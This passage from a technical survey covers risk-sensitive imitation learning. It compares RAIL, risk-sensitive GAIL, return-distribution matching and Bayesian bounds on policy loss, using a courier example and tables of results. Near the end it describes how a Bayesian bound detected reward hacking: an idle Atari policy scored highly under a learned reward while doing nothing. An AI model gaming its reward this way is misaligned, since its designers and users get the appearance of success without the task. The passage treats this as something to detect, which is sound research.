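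Tests on physical robots are usually small. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites one team's standard of 50 hardware runs per task, policy and condition, and calculates that estimating even a simple success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs. If a policy completes 50 runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is above the collision rate on the courier's shortcut.

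### Repeating the comparison with noise

Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL implementation but did not find the poor tail performance that Santara and colleagues had reported. If their result is typical, part of RAIL's apparent advantage came from unusually weak GAIL runs.

They did not find this surprising, because the physics and rewards in these tasks are deterministic and the policy is the only source of chance. The claim about the policy is slightly too strong, since the runs also start from random states, as Block and colleagues note for later versions of the tasks. But a bad run in these tasks still comes mostly from the learner's own mistakes, whereas a courier who makes no mistakes can still have a collision on the shortcut. The original experiments therefore tested whether RAIL makes a learner more reliable, not how it would choose between a short, risky road and a longer,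 safe one.

Lacotte and colleagues also question one of the published gradients. When the classifier changes, the effect on a run's score should depend on the states and actions in that run. The published derivation replaces part of this calculation with a single number that depends only on the run's length and the discount factor. They corrected the gradient in their version of RAIL. It is unclear whether the code behind the 2017 results contained the error.

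Lacotte and colleagues' remaining objection is that RAIL's objective compares the learner's average and tail with the demonstrator's average alone. Even a perfect copy of a courier who takes the shortcut would be penalized for its collisions. Santara and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to reduce tail risk whatever the demonstrator's preferences. RAIL is therefore a method for cautious imitation, whereas Lacotte and colleagues' method tries to copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

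To create real outcome risk, they added noise to four tasks, then trained each method ten times and measured the worst 30% of runs. RAIL had a clearly better tail than GAIL only on Walker, at −6,012 ± 215 compared with −5,341 ± 352 (95% intervals). It also did better on Hopper and CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but the intervals overlapped. On Pendulum, where the learner swings a pendulum upright, its tail was slightly worse and its average cost was 27% higher. The test may understate what RAIL can do on Hopper and Walker, because the tail term had a weight of only 0.05 there, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 in the original experiments.

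A tail term can improve an imitating policy's worst runs, but it does so unreliably, and the size of the gains reported in 2017 is doubtful. Lazzati and Metelli point out a structural limit of RAIL, whose policies, like GAIL's, ignore past costs that the best policy for CVaR may need to track.

Success at walking may not carry over to driving or navigation either. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied reinforcement learning with known costs and a safety budget of 25 per run. On one navigation task, a standard method had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. They tried four stronger kinds of constraint, some of which targeted the tail directly, but performance collapsed before the tail came within budget. On the walking tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper, several methods brought the tail within budget while the robots still moved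 well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce runs that are both safe and useful. Such runs were common in the walking tasks and rare among dense hazards.

### Tail failures in recent driving policies

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies on 10,000 short scenes, with the surrounding traffic replayed from recordings. A policy trained to imitate about 52 days of human driving was the most human-like of those tested, but it caused a collision in 1.6% of scenes. Another policy, which learned mostly by driving among copies of itself in simulation, with a reward for avoiding collisions and three hours of human driving as a guide, caused collisions in 0.6%. When the imitation policy controlled every car, its rate of collisions of any kind rose from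 4.4% to 6.1%. The most human-like policy therefore need not be the safest, although this comparison is with another learned policy, not with the human drivers.

The same study found that demonstrations can make the tail less severe. Without any human data, 23.3% of the collisions caused by the simulation-trained policy involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially. That share fell to 2.0% with a small amount of human data.

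Ordinary driving tests can miss such failures. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in dangerous simulated scenes, where they collided 28.0% and 37.5% of the time. Further training on scenes aimed at each planner's weaknesses reduced these rates to 12.2% and 19.2%, while SparseDrive's collision rate in ordinary driving did not change. Training on dangerous scenes that were not aimed at either planner left DiffusionDrive's rate at 38.8%, even though it gave DiffusionDrive the best collision score when the test compared its plans with recordings instead of letting it drive. The scenes are artificial, so these rates do not estimate how often the planners would crash on real roads.

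Newer imitation methods often rely on the designer, rather than a classifier, to define danger. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) sets explicit safety limits in terms of CVaR. The policy is penalized only when it breaks these limits; otherwise, the learner simply imitates. For the courier, a designer could set a minimum distance from other vans, and the learner would depart from the demonstrations only where copying them broke that limit.

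*TAIL-Safe* (2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and monitors it while a robot works. The monitor scores each proposed action by whether the robot is likely to keep the object visible, recognisable and within its grasp, and steers the robot back when the score approaches zero. Learning these scores takes many examples of failure, which demonstrations rarely contain, so the researchers collected them in a detailed simulation of the workspace, where failed grasps cause no damage.

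## Matching the demonstrator's whole distribution of outcomes

To copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which RAIL ignores, Lacotte and colleagues aim for the lowest possible expected cost with a CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's:

minimise E[C(π)] subject to CVaR_α[C(π)] ≤ CVaR_α[C(π_E)],

where C(π) is the total cost of a run under the learner's policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy.

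Suppose the learner knows the courier's costs and defines the tail as the worst 10% of outcomes. If the courier takes the main road, the limit is 10, which rules out the shortcut because its CVaR is 32. If the courier takes the shortcut, the limit is 32, and the learner also takes the shortcut because its mean cost is lower. The learner copies either choice without first inferring a risk measure.

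### From a limit on CVaR to a new kind of matching

A real learner doesn't know the costs, so it can't solve this problem directly. Lacotte and colleagues first turn the limit into a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of E[C(π)] − E[C(π_E)] + λ (CVaR_α[C(π)] − CVaR_α[C(π_E)]).

If the learner's CVaR is above the limit, maximising over λ makes the expression infinite. Otherwise the maximum is the difference in means. This problem therefore has the same solutions as the original one.

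They then have the learner minimise the largest value of the expression over all cost functions f, rather than its value under the true cost function, so that the learner compares well with the demonstrator whatever the demonstrator wants. This largest value is never negative, because every policy scores zero when f is zero everywhere. A perfect copy of the demonstrator scores zero under every f, so no policy can beat it. The new problem therefore no longer rewards a learner for improving on the demonstrator's average, as the original did.

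To make training practical, they reverse the order of the optimisation and search a short list of values for λ. Once λ is fixed, the limit becomes a penalty, and a lower average can offset a heavier tail. They also add GAIL's reward for randomness and a penalty on f that reduces overfitting to a small set of demonstrations.

The last step uses the risk envelope. The mean plus λ times the CVaR, divided by 1 + λ, is a coherent risk measure, so it equals the highest expected cost over a set of reweighted runs. Each run has weight (1 + λζ)/(1 + λ), where ζ lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1. Reweighting the runs changes how often each pair of state and action occurs, so a policy now has a whole set of occupancy measures, D(π). Lacotte and colleagues prove that, for a fixed λ, maximising over f is the same as computing

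max over d in D(π), min over d′ in D(π_E) of the difference between d and d′,

where the penalty on f determines how to measure the difference.

In two of the paper's tasks, α is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, so the method can weight a run at 0.67 to 1.78 times its actual frequency. For a courier who takes the shortcut and has a true collision rate of 5%, D(π_E) would then cover rates from 3.3% to 8.9%. At λ = 0, D(π_E) contains only the true rate, and the method reduces to GAIL.

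The comparison requires every reweighting of the learner's runs to resemble some reweighting of the demonstrator's, but not the reverse. A learner whose runs vary less than the demonstrator's can therefore score perfectly, which is appropriate if the goal is to do no worse than the demonstrator.

Training resembles GAIL's, with a classifier supplying the cost function, but it gives extra weight to the learner's runs that look least like the demonstrator's and to the demonstrator's own least typical runs. With the settings above, runs in either tail have 2.67 times the weight of other runs in the classifier's update. Unlike RAIL, risk-sensitive GAIL can therefore compare any collisions in the courier's recordings with the learner's own.

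A second version of the method measures the difference between two distributions by Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one into the other. Effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

### Close occupancy, different tails

One learner in the previous section crashes on one trip in 100. If its clean trips cost 10, the same as the courier's, its average cost would be 10.5, which is 0.5 more than the courier's. But the worst tenth of its trips would contain all the crashes and average 15, so the CVaRs would differ by 5, which is 0.5 divided by 0.1. At the worst 1%, the difference would be 50.

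Lacotte and colleagues prove a general version. They consider all environments, all cost functions that do not change too steeply, and all pairs of policies whose occupancy measures are within a Wasserstein distance δ of each other. The largest possible gap between the CVaRs of two such policies is at least δ/α. This result concerns the worst case and does not give the size of a typical gap.

As δ shrinks to zero, so does this bound. Whether the actual gap also disappears depends on memory. The occupancy measure of a memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current state, determines the policy in every state it visits:

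π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, b), with the sum over all actions b.

Between two memoryless policies, a difference in tails can therefore only come from an imperfect match.

If the demonstrator has memory, a memoryless copy can match its occupancy measure but not its distribution of outcomes. Suppose that a run has ten steps, all in the same state, and that the demonstrator takes an action costing 1 at exactly one step, chosen at random, and actions costing nothing at the others. A memoryless copy takes the costly action with probability 0.1 at each step. Its occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's exactly, and both have an average cost of 1 per run. But the copy sometimes takes the costly action three or four times in a run, and sometimes never. The average cost of its worst 10% of runs is about 2.85, compared with 1 for the demonstrator.

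More demonstrations or a better classifier can improve an imperfect match, but neither can fix this. Risk-sensitive GAIL also trains memoryless policies. In this example, such a policy could reduce its tail risk only by taking the costly step less often, which would also change its average cost.

Forgetting can also make the tail better. A demonstrator who takes ten costly steps on one run in ten, and none on the others, also averages 1, but has a CVaR of 10 at the worst 10%. The memoryless copy is the same as before, so its CVaR is still 2.85. The copy is safer than this demonstrator, but it still fails to reproduce the demonstrator's risk profile.

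### Results on four noisy tasks

Lacotte and colleagues compared their classifier-based version with GAIL and RAIL on the four noisy tasks from the previous section. The table gives costs, with 95% intervals. The combined criterion is the mean cost plus λ times the average over the worst 30% of runs, with λ = 0.5 on CartPole and Pendulum and 0.05 on Hopper and Walker.

| Task and measure | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
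|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, worst 30% | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| CartPole, combined | −479 | −350 ± 31 | −398 ± 11 | −425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum, combined | 362 | 1,656 ± 63 | 1,973 ± 106 | 1,616 ± 109 |
| Hopper, combined | −6,375 | −5,673 ± 202 | −5,895 ± 231 | −5,882 ± 209 |
| Walker, combined | −7,973 | −6,809 ± 269 | −7,194 ± 251 | −7,226 ± 239 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL had its clearest success on CartPole, where it closed just over half of the gap in tail outcomes between GAIL and the demonstrator, while RAIL closed 29%. On Pendulum, risk-sensitive GAIL scored about the same as GAIL, and no method came close to the demonstrator.

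According to the paper's summary, risk-sensitive GAIL performs best on the risk-sensitive criteria for Hopper and Walker. On Hopper, however, RAIL is ahead by 13 on the combined criterion, which is a tie given intervals of more than 200 on either side. This criterion also depends almost entirely on the average, because λ is 0.05.

These figures average over the last 100 policies from each training run. Lacotte and colleagues also report results for the best ten of those 100, where their method's advantage is often clearer, although RAIL stays ahead by 15 on Hopper's combined criterion. Choosing the best ten requires the true cost function, which an imitation learner doesn't have. It also improves GAIL's worst-30% average on CartPole from −109 to −258. Much of GAIL's poor tail performance there seems to come from instability between updates, like the swings Block and colleagues found in behavioural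 clones.

Only the CartPole and Pendulum experiments tested whether a learner can copy an attitude to risk, because the researchers trained only those demonstrators to control CVaR. They trained the Hopper and Walker demonstrators without noise, then made costs most variable in situations these demonstrators rarely entered. A learner could therefore avoid much of the noise by staying close to the demonstrator's usual behaviour.

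All the methods trained on 100 demonstrations, while the original GAIL experiments used between 1 and 20. Tail estimates need more data than averages, and even 100 demonstrations may be too few when disasters are rare. Doubling the earlier sample of 50 shortcut trips to 100 would reduce the standard error of the CVaR only from about 17 to about 12. Small samples are a bigger problem for risk-sensitive GAIL than for RAIL, because risk-sensitive GAIL uses the demonstrator's tail as its target.

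The Wasserstein version did worse than the classifier-based one on CartPole, the only task for which the paper reports it. The worst 30% of its runs averaged −59, compared with −30 for a Wasserstein form of GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that their networks were too small for this version and expect it to do better on harder problems.

### Remembering the running total

Matching the mean and one CVaR leaves most of the distribution unconstrained. Two couriers can have the same mean and CVaR but very different outcomes on their worst 1% of days. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli instead match the whole distribution of total reward, and therefore of total cost, assuming that the learner knows the reward function.

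They measure the mismatch by Wasserstein distance, this time between distributions of totals. For two equally large samples of runs, the distance can be calculated by sorting each sample by total, pairing the runs in order, and averaging the gaps between their totals. In the ten-step example, the distance between the demonstrator and the memoryless copy is about 0.70.

If the distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε and the CVaRs by at most ε/α, for every worst share α at once. The factor 1/α also appears in the theorem on occupancy measures, but here it gives an upper limit on the gap. Total variation distance, a stricter measure, compares the probability of each exact total. Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching the distribution by this measure can take a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

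They also show that memoryless policies can fail badly over just three steps, using a problem like the following. On half of days, the courier has a morning delay that costs 1. Later, the courier can take a coffee break, which also costs 1, and does so only on days without a delay, so every day costs 1. A learner that forgets the delay has a total cost of 1 on only half of its days and 0 or 2 on the rest, however often it takes the break. Its Wasserstein distance from the courier is 0.5.

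A learner that remembered the full history would solve this, but there are usually far too many possible histories to learn from. Lazzati and Metelli prove that remembering the running total of rewards is enough. For each state, step and running total, the learner copies how often the demonstrator chose each action. Its total rewards then have exactly the same distribution as the demonstrator's, even if the demonstrator's choices depended on much more of the history.

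In the ten-step example, the demonstrator might pick the costly step in advance. The learner can't observe this choice, but it can observe that a demonstrator who hasn't yet taken a costly step does so with probability 1/10 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, and so on, up to 1 at the last. The demonstrator never takes a second costly step. A learner that copies these frequencies takes exactly one costly step per run.

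Running totals can still take a huge number of values, so the learner rounds each reward to a multiple of θ. If a run has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, rounding adds at most Hθ to the distance. A smaller θ gives a closer match but needs more memory.

Lazzati and Metelli propose two algorithms. RS-BC, a form of behavioural cloning, estimates action frequencies by counting actions in the demonstrations. RS-KT, which also requires the transition probabilities, estimates the demonstrator's distribution of totals, then uses a linear programme to find the policy whose distribution is closest to it.

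Both methods have an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed to get within a distance ε with high probability. The bound for RS-BC grows as H⁶/ε³ and also with the numbers of states and actions, while the bound for RS-KT grows as H²/ε² regardless of those numbers. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by about eight for RS-BC and by four for RS-KT.

RS-KT needs less data because it matches only the totals, but the policy it learns can reach those totals in a different way from the demonstrator. In the ten-step example, a policy that always takes the costly step first has a total of 1 on every run, so it would satisfy RS-KT. This is harmless if the known reward is complete. But if the courier avoids the shortcut because it passes a school, and the reward omits this, RS-KT would not discourage the policy from taking the shortcut. RS-BC would still copy the courier's choice of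 road.

Lazzati and Metelli tested both algorithms on 50 small, randomly generated problems. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator after 10,000 demonstrations.

| Demonstrator and rounding | Ordinary cloning | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, θ = 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| With memory, θ = 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.106 |
| Memoryless, θ = 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

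When the demonstrator had memory, ordinary cloning stopped improving, while RS-BC and RS-KT with fine rounding kept getting closer to the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes. Coarse rounding made RS-KT worse than ordinary cloning. When the demonstrator was memoryless, ordinary cloning worked best, because it had fewer frequencies to estimate and remembering the total didn't help.

In larger problems with 300 states, RS-BC's distribution of outcomes was still 0.166 away from the demonstrator's after 10,000 demonstrations, while the estimate of the demonstrator's distribution that RS-KT relies on was within 0.008. The researchers skipped RS-KT's final planning step to save computation, so this is indirect evidence, but they argue that the finished policy's error would be at most twice the estimate's error.

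The theory covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and the tests used no data from people. Some robots already use policies with memory, such as recurrent neural networks, but Lazzati and Metelli found no earlier work on imitation with such policies that addressed memory arising from an attitude to risk.

### Matching when the reward is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the reward can't keep a running total of it, but it could try to match the demonstrator's distribution of totals under every possible reward function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a moderate number of demonstrations is enough to estimate all these distributions at once. The bound grows as SAH³/ε², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. But to find a policy that matches all the distributions, the learner must know the transition probabilities and may have to remember its entire history.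 Lazzati and Metelli have no practical algorithm for this step.

The problem is easier if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng assume. The learner can then track the running total of each feature. If it copies the demonstrator's action frequencies for every combination of state, step and feature totals, it matches the demonstrator's distribution of total reward whatever the weights are. In the courier example, the learner would count main-road trips, clear runs by the shortcut and collisions.

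Santos and colleagues use memory without needing a reward function. They score each run by how much its own visits to states and actions differ from a target occupancy measure, then apply the entropic risk measure to the scores. In the ten-step example, this encourages the learner to take the costly step exactly once per run. Their planner needs a simulator and has to remember which states and actions it has already visited.

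The method was tested in a grid where some squares could trap the learner but never trapped the demonstrator. Raising the risk-aversion parameter β from 0.02 to 500 reduced the worst mismatch in 128 runs from 0.81 to 0.44, but increased the average mismatch from 0.106 to 0.192. The most cautious learner mostly avoided the difficult squares for the first 40 steps, when getting trapped would have affected its score more than it would later.

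This method makes individual runs more consistent, which is a different goal from reproducing a risk profile. If a demonstrator takes ten costly steps on one run in ten and none on the other nine, the target occupancy averages one costly step per run. The method would then favour a learner that takes one costly step on every run, even though the demonstrator never does this.

### Inferring a distribution of rewards

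Distributional IRL, the method of Wu and colleagues, looks for a distribution of rewards under which the demonstrator's outcomes have first-order stochastic dominance over the learner's. This means the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given threshold.

To measure how far this condition is violated, the method sorts and pairs samples of total reward, as in the Wasserstein calculation, but counts only the differences where the learner does better. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current rewards and adjusting the rewards to reduce the violation, while keeping them close to a prior.

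Because the designer fixes the risk measure, a wrong choice can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose the courier takes the main road to avoid tail risk, and the method starts from the true costs. If the designer chooses CVaR at the worst 10%, the learner also takes the main road, and there is no violation. If the designer chooses the mean, the learner takes the shortcut and beats the courier by 6 on 95% of trips, a violation of 5.7. The method can remove the violation by raising the cost of a collision above 124, but this would wrongly attribute the courier's choice to an aversion to damage rather than to tail risk.

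The choice of risk measure mattered in Wu and colleagues' tests. They used a version of HalfCheetah with occasional large penalties for high speed, and a demonstrator trained with CVaR. The learner's average return (higher is better) was 3,540 with CVaR at the worst 5%, but 1,755 and 445 with two risk-seeking measures. The 3,540 figure is slightly uncertain because the paper's main comparison gives 3,469 for the same method and lists 3,540 as the demonstrator's score.

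In that comparison, with only ten demonstrations, distributional IRL came close to the demonstrator's average return on HalfCheetah and Hopper and slightly exceeded it on Walker. Behavioural cloning did worse on all three. These averages are a poor guide to the worst runs. For HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues also compared whole distributions of returns, and found that distributional IRL matched the demonstrator's much more closely than a Bayesian IRL method that matches only means.

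The method works entirely from recordings, so it can be used where practice is dangerous or impossible. But it samples the learner's actions only in states that the demonstrator visited, so it gets no direct information about the states that the learner's own mistakes would lead to. Compounding errors therefore remain a concern, as in behavioural cloning.

Wu and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward model no longer improve its objective. The proof assumes step-by-step risk scoring and an exact solution to each policy update. It doesn't show that the learner's CVaR is close to the demonstrator's or that the inferred rewards are correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards could fit the same behaviour.

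### What each method needs and guarantees

The choice between these methods depends mainly on whether the designer can write down the costs. If the designer can, and the demonstrator reacts to past results, RS-BC and RS-KT have the strongest guarantees, but only for problems small enough to list every state. Risk-sensitive GAIL and distributional IRL can handle unknown costs and larger problems, but their learners have no memory of past costs.

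| Method | Reward or cost | Other requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | Unknown | Practice runs; choice of α and λ | None for a finite number of demonstrations |
| RS-BC | Known | Memory of the running total | Distance of at most ε, given enough demonstrations |
| RS-KT | Known | Transition probabilities; memory of the running total | Same, with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states |
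| Matching under every reward | Unknown | Transition probabilities; possibly full memory; an algorithm not yet available | Distance of at most 2ε under every reward |
| Distributional IRL | Unknown, may be random | Choice of risk measure and prior | Training approaches a stationary point |

None of the practical methods for unknown costs lets a designer calculate how much worse the learner might be than the demonstrator from a given set of demonstrations.

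## Bounding the performance of an imitating policy with high confidence

The bound is on the policy loss, which is how much worse the learner's policy does on average than the best policy, measured by the demonstrator's true reward. Nobody observes that reward, so the loss can't be measured directly. The learner has only the demonstrations and, usually, a model of how the environment responds to its actions.

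The scale of the reward has to be fixed first, because multiplying every cost by ten makes every loss ten times larger without changing anyone's behaviour. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1. In the courier example, the known costs of the main road (10) and a clear run by the shortcut (4) fix the scale instead.

### Bounds from matched features

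Abbeel and Ng showed that if a learner matches the demonstrator's feature expectations to within ε, its expected reward is within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the reward weights. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner's policy loss is therefore at most ε.

The difficulty is that the learner has to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from recordings. With k features between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

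m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

For 8 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes about 9,200 demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum derive a tighter bound. The loss is greatest when all the weight is on the feature whose expectation differs most between the two policies, so it can't exceed that difference. Suppose the courier takes the main road and the learner takes the shortcut. Their expected counts per trip differ by 1 for the main road, 0.95 for a clear shortcut and 0.05 for a collision. Abbeel and Ng's version gives a bound of 1.38 (the square root of the summed squares), and the tighter version gives 1. But if the courier's weights are 10 for the main road, 4 for a clear shortcut and 144 for a collision, the true loss is only 11 − 10 = 1 in those units, or 0.006 once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

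The bound is so high because it allows for a courier who cares only about using the main road. It also doesn't account for rare events, so it would still be 1 if collisions happened twice as often.

### Sorting the losses under plausible rewards

Brown and Niekum's own method concentrates on rewards that fit the demonstrations. It works for any policy, including one written by hand, and has four steps:

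1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, using Bayesian IRL.
2. For each one, find the best policy and calculate how much worse the learner's policy does.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th smallest as the bound, where k = Nq + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − ½, rounded up.

Here q is the quantile of interest and z sets the confidence level. With 1,000 independent samples, a 95% quantile and 95% confidence (z = 1.645), k is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, which rounds up to 961, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss. The 950th, the natural estimate of the quantile, would be too low about half the time.

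The formula uses a normal approximation. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) gives the exact binomial formula. Under that formula, the 961st loss has a confidence of 94.0%, so a strict 95% requires the 962nd. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss would not be high enough for 95% confidence.

The sampled rewards should also be independent, but the program explores the posterior by a random walk, so neighbouring steps give similar rewards. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100, and then kept only every 20th to reduce this dependence, which left about 495 rewards.

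Take the learner that starts out considering 60 and 200 equally likely as the cost of a collision, with β = 0.5. It watches the courier take the main road and does the same. Its loss is 3.2 if a collision costs 60 and 0 if it costs 200. After one observed trip, the probability of 60 is 0.16, so the 95% quantile of the loss is 3.2. After two trips, that probability is 0.036 and the quantile is 0. About 36 of 1,000 samples would then have a loss of 3.2, and the 961st smallest is 0 provided that no more than 39 do. By chance, more than 39 do about a quarter of the time, and the bound stays at 3.2. After three trips, the probability of 60 is 0.007 and the bound is almost certainly 0. (Brown and Niekum's program would take longer to get there, because it deletes repeated pairs of state and action and would count three identical trips as one.)

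### Tests on grids and a simulated highway

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random grid worlds of 81 squares, with eight types of terrain whose penalties the learner had to infer. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time. They used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to produce the learner's policy so that they could compare their bound with a later one for the same algorithm by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, which grows more slowly with the number of features. The first two rows of the table show how far the bound exceeded the true loss on average, and the third shows the bound itself. Accuracy is the share of worlds in which the bound was at least as high as the true loss.

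| Bound, at 95% confidence | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

No policy in these worlds can have a loss above 10, so the older bound says nothing at all until the learner has seen about 200 demonstrations. According to Brown and Niekum, it would need 23,146 to match what their method achieves with one. (Their printed formula gives about 11,800 for eight features, which hardly changes the comparison.)

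The conditions favoured the new method, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the learner's prior and the demonstrations were optimal. In a second test, the demonstrator chose a random action 20% of the time. With β between 1 and 10, the bounds were still accurate and tighter than the feature-based bound. With β = 50, the learner treated the random actions as deliberate, and its bounds were often too low.

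The highway test checked whether the bound could rank three ready-made policies after a single demonstration, in which the car avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. One policy drove safely but preferred the right lane, another ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-based bound | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
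| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-based bound ranks the safe driver last for the same reason that it gives little weight to the courier's collisions. Lane use differs on every step and collisions are comparatively rare, so the bound mostly measures time spent in the right lane. The bound computed from the posterior ranks the policies correctly because the posterior reflects what the demonstrator did when another car was close.

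### What the two percentages cover

The 95% confidence level concerns sampling error. If the learner repeated the calculation with fresh samples from the same posterior, the bound would be at or above the posterior's 95% quantile at least 95% of the time. With a faster computer, the designer can raise the confidence level as close to 100% as they like.

Given its prior and its model of the demonstrator, the learner believes with at least 95% probability that the loss is no higher than the 95% quantile. Only more evidence about the demonstrator can improve this belief. Like any VaR, the quantile does not measure how bad the loss is in the remaining 5%. Brown and Niekum note that CVaR could replace VaR in their method.

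Neither percentage protects against a faulty model. The noisy grid test showed the effect of a wrong likelihood. If the courier avoids the shortcut because it passes a school, and no feature records schools, no sampled reward will include that reason. A bad prior can determine the bound before the learner has seen a single trip. If the learner starts out 99% sure that the penalty for a collision is 200, it gives the main road a bound of 0.

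In the remaining case, the demonstrator is not risk-neutral. The tail-averse courier, for example, counts a collision as 60, but the softmax model can't represent this courier's caution. As a result, after three trips the learner assigns a probability of 99.3% to the wrong cost, 200. After ten trips, it assigns the correct cost, 60, a probability below one in ten million.

On the original roads this does no harm, because the main road is this courier's best choice. If the learner reaches the narrow gate, where passing through is certain to cause damage and the detour costs 100, it takes the detour with a bound of 0 on its loss. The true loss is 40, whatever the courier's attitude to risk. Raising the quantile to 99% or drawing a million samples would leave the bound at 0.

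For the pessimistic courier, who also counts a collision as 60 but overestimates how often collisions happen, the bound fails even when the setting stays the same. The learner keeps to the main road and the bound is 0, but the loss under the courier's own costs and the true odds is 3.2 on every trip.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a general test for such problems. A behavioural model is robust to a given error if, whenever the wrong model and the right one predict the same behaviour, the two rewards behind the predictions are within ε of each other. The model fails the test if even one such pair of rewards is further apart than ε. The rewards of the damage-averse and tail-averse couriers, with collision costs of 144 and 60, are such a pair. The paper also notes that this is a worst-case standard, and that a designer who knows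 which rewards are likely could instead require a small error with high probability.

### Ranked demonstrations and video games

Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers. For an Atari video game, that means more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the planning by using ranked demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, assumes that a person shown runs i and j prefers j with probability

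exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))),

where R is the total reward of a run. Checking a candidate reward now takes only some addition, because the learner never has to work out what the best policy would be.

A neural network learns 64 features of the game screen, partly from the rankings and partly from side tasks such as predicting the next frame. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the posterior covers only the weights. The program adds up the features of each demonstration once and reuses the totals for every candidate set of weights. With 12 demonstrations and 66 pairwise rankings, it drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. To evaluate a policy, it estimates the policy's feature totals once and multiplies them by each sampled set of weights to get a return. The 5th percentile of these returns is a lower bound on the policy's performance,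 not a bound on how far it falls short of the best policy.

Brown and colleagues used the bound to look for reward hacking, where a policy scores well under the learned reward without doing the intended task. Longer games were usually better in the demonstrations, so a policy might earn a high learned reward just by surviving. They tested this with a policy that never presses a button. The figures below are returns, so higher is better.

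| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy has by far the highest mean but a very low 5th percentile, so the bound correctly marks it as risky. In Breakout, the bound is misleading because it makes the strongest player look far riskier than the idle one. This is probably because no demonstration scored above 32, so the rankings didn't show whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. After the researchers added one run by each policy, ranking the strong player's best and the idle policy's worst, the strong player's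 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. A low bound can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that the demonstrations included nothing like it.

The bound also ranked four human players of Beam Rider correctly, including one who moved and fired convincingly while trying not to hit anything. But the learned returns are not in game points, so nobody can check how often the bound holds, which Brown and Niekum could do on their grids. The results support using the bound to compare policies, but they don't show that a 95% confidence bound holds 95% of the time.

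### Asking for more, and knowing when to stop

If the bound is too high, the learner can ask for help where it is most likely to be wrong. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) calculates the loss quantile for each possible starting state. The learner asks for a demonstration in the state with the highest value, updates its posterior, and repeats until every value is below a threshold. In one grid world with few informative states, learners that asked at random needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01. In a simulated table-setting task, the learner used the same rule to choose arrangements in which to ask where a spoon or a vase should go, and this reduced placement errors faster than asking at random.

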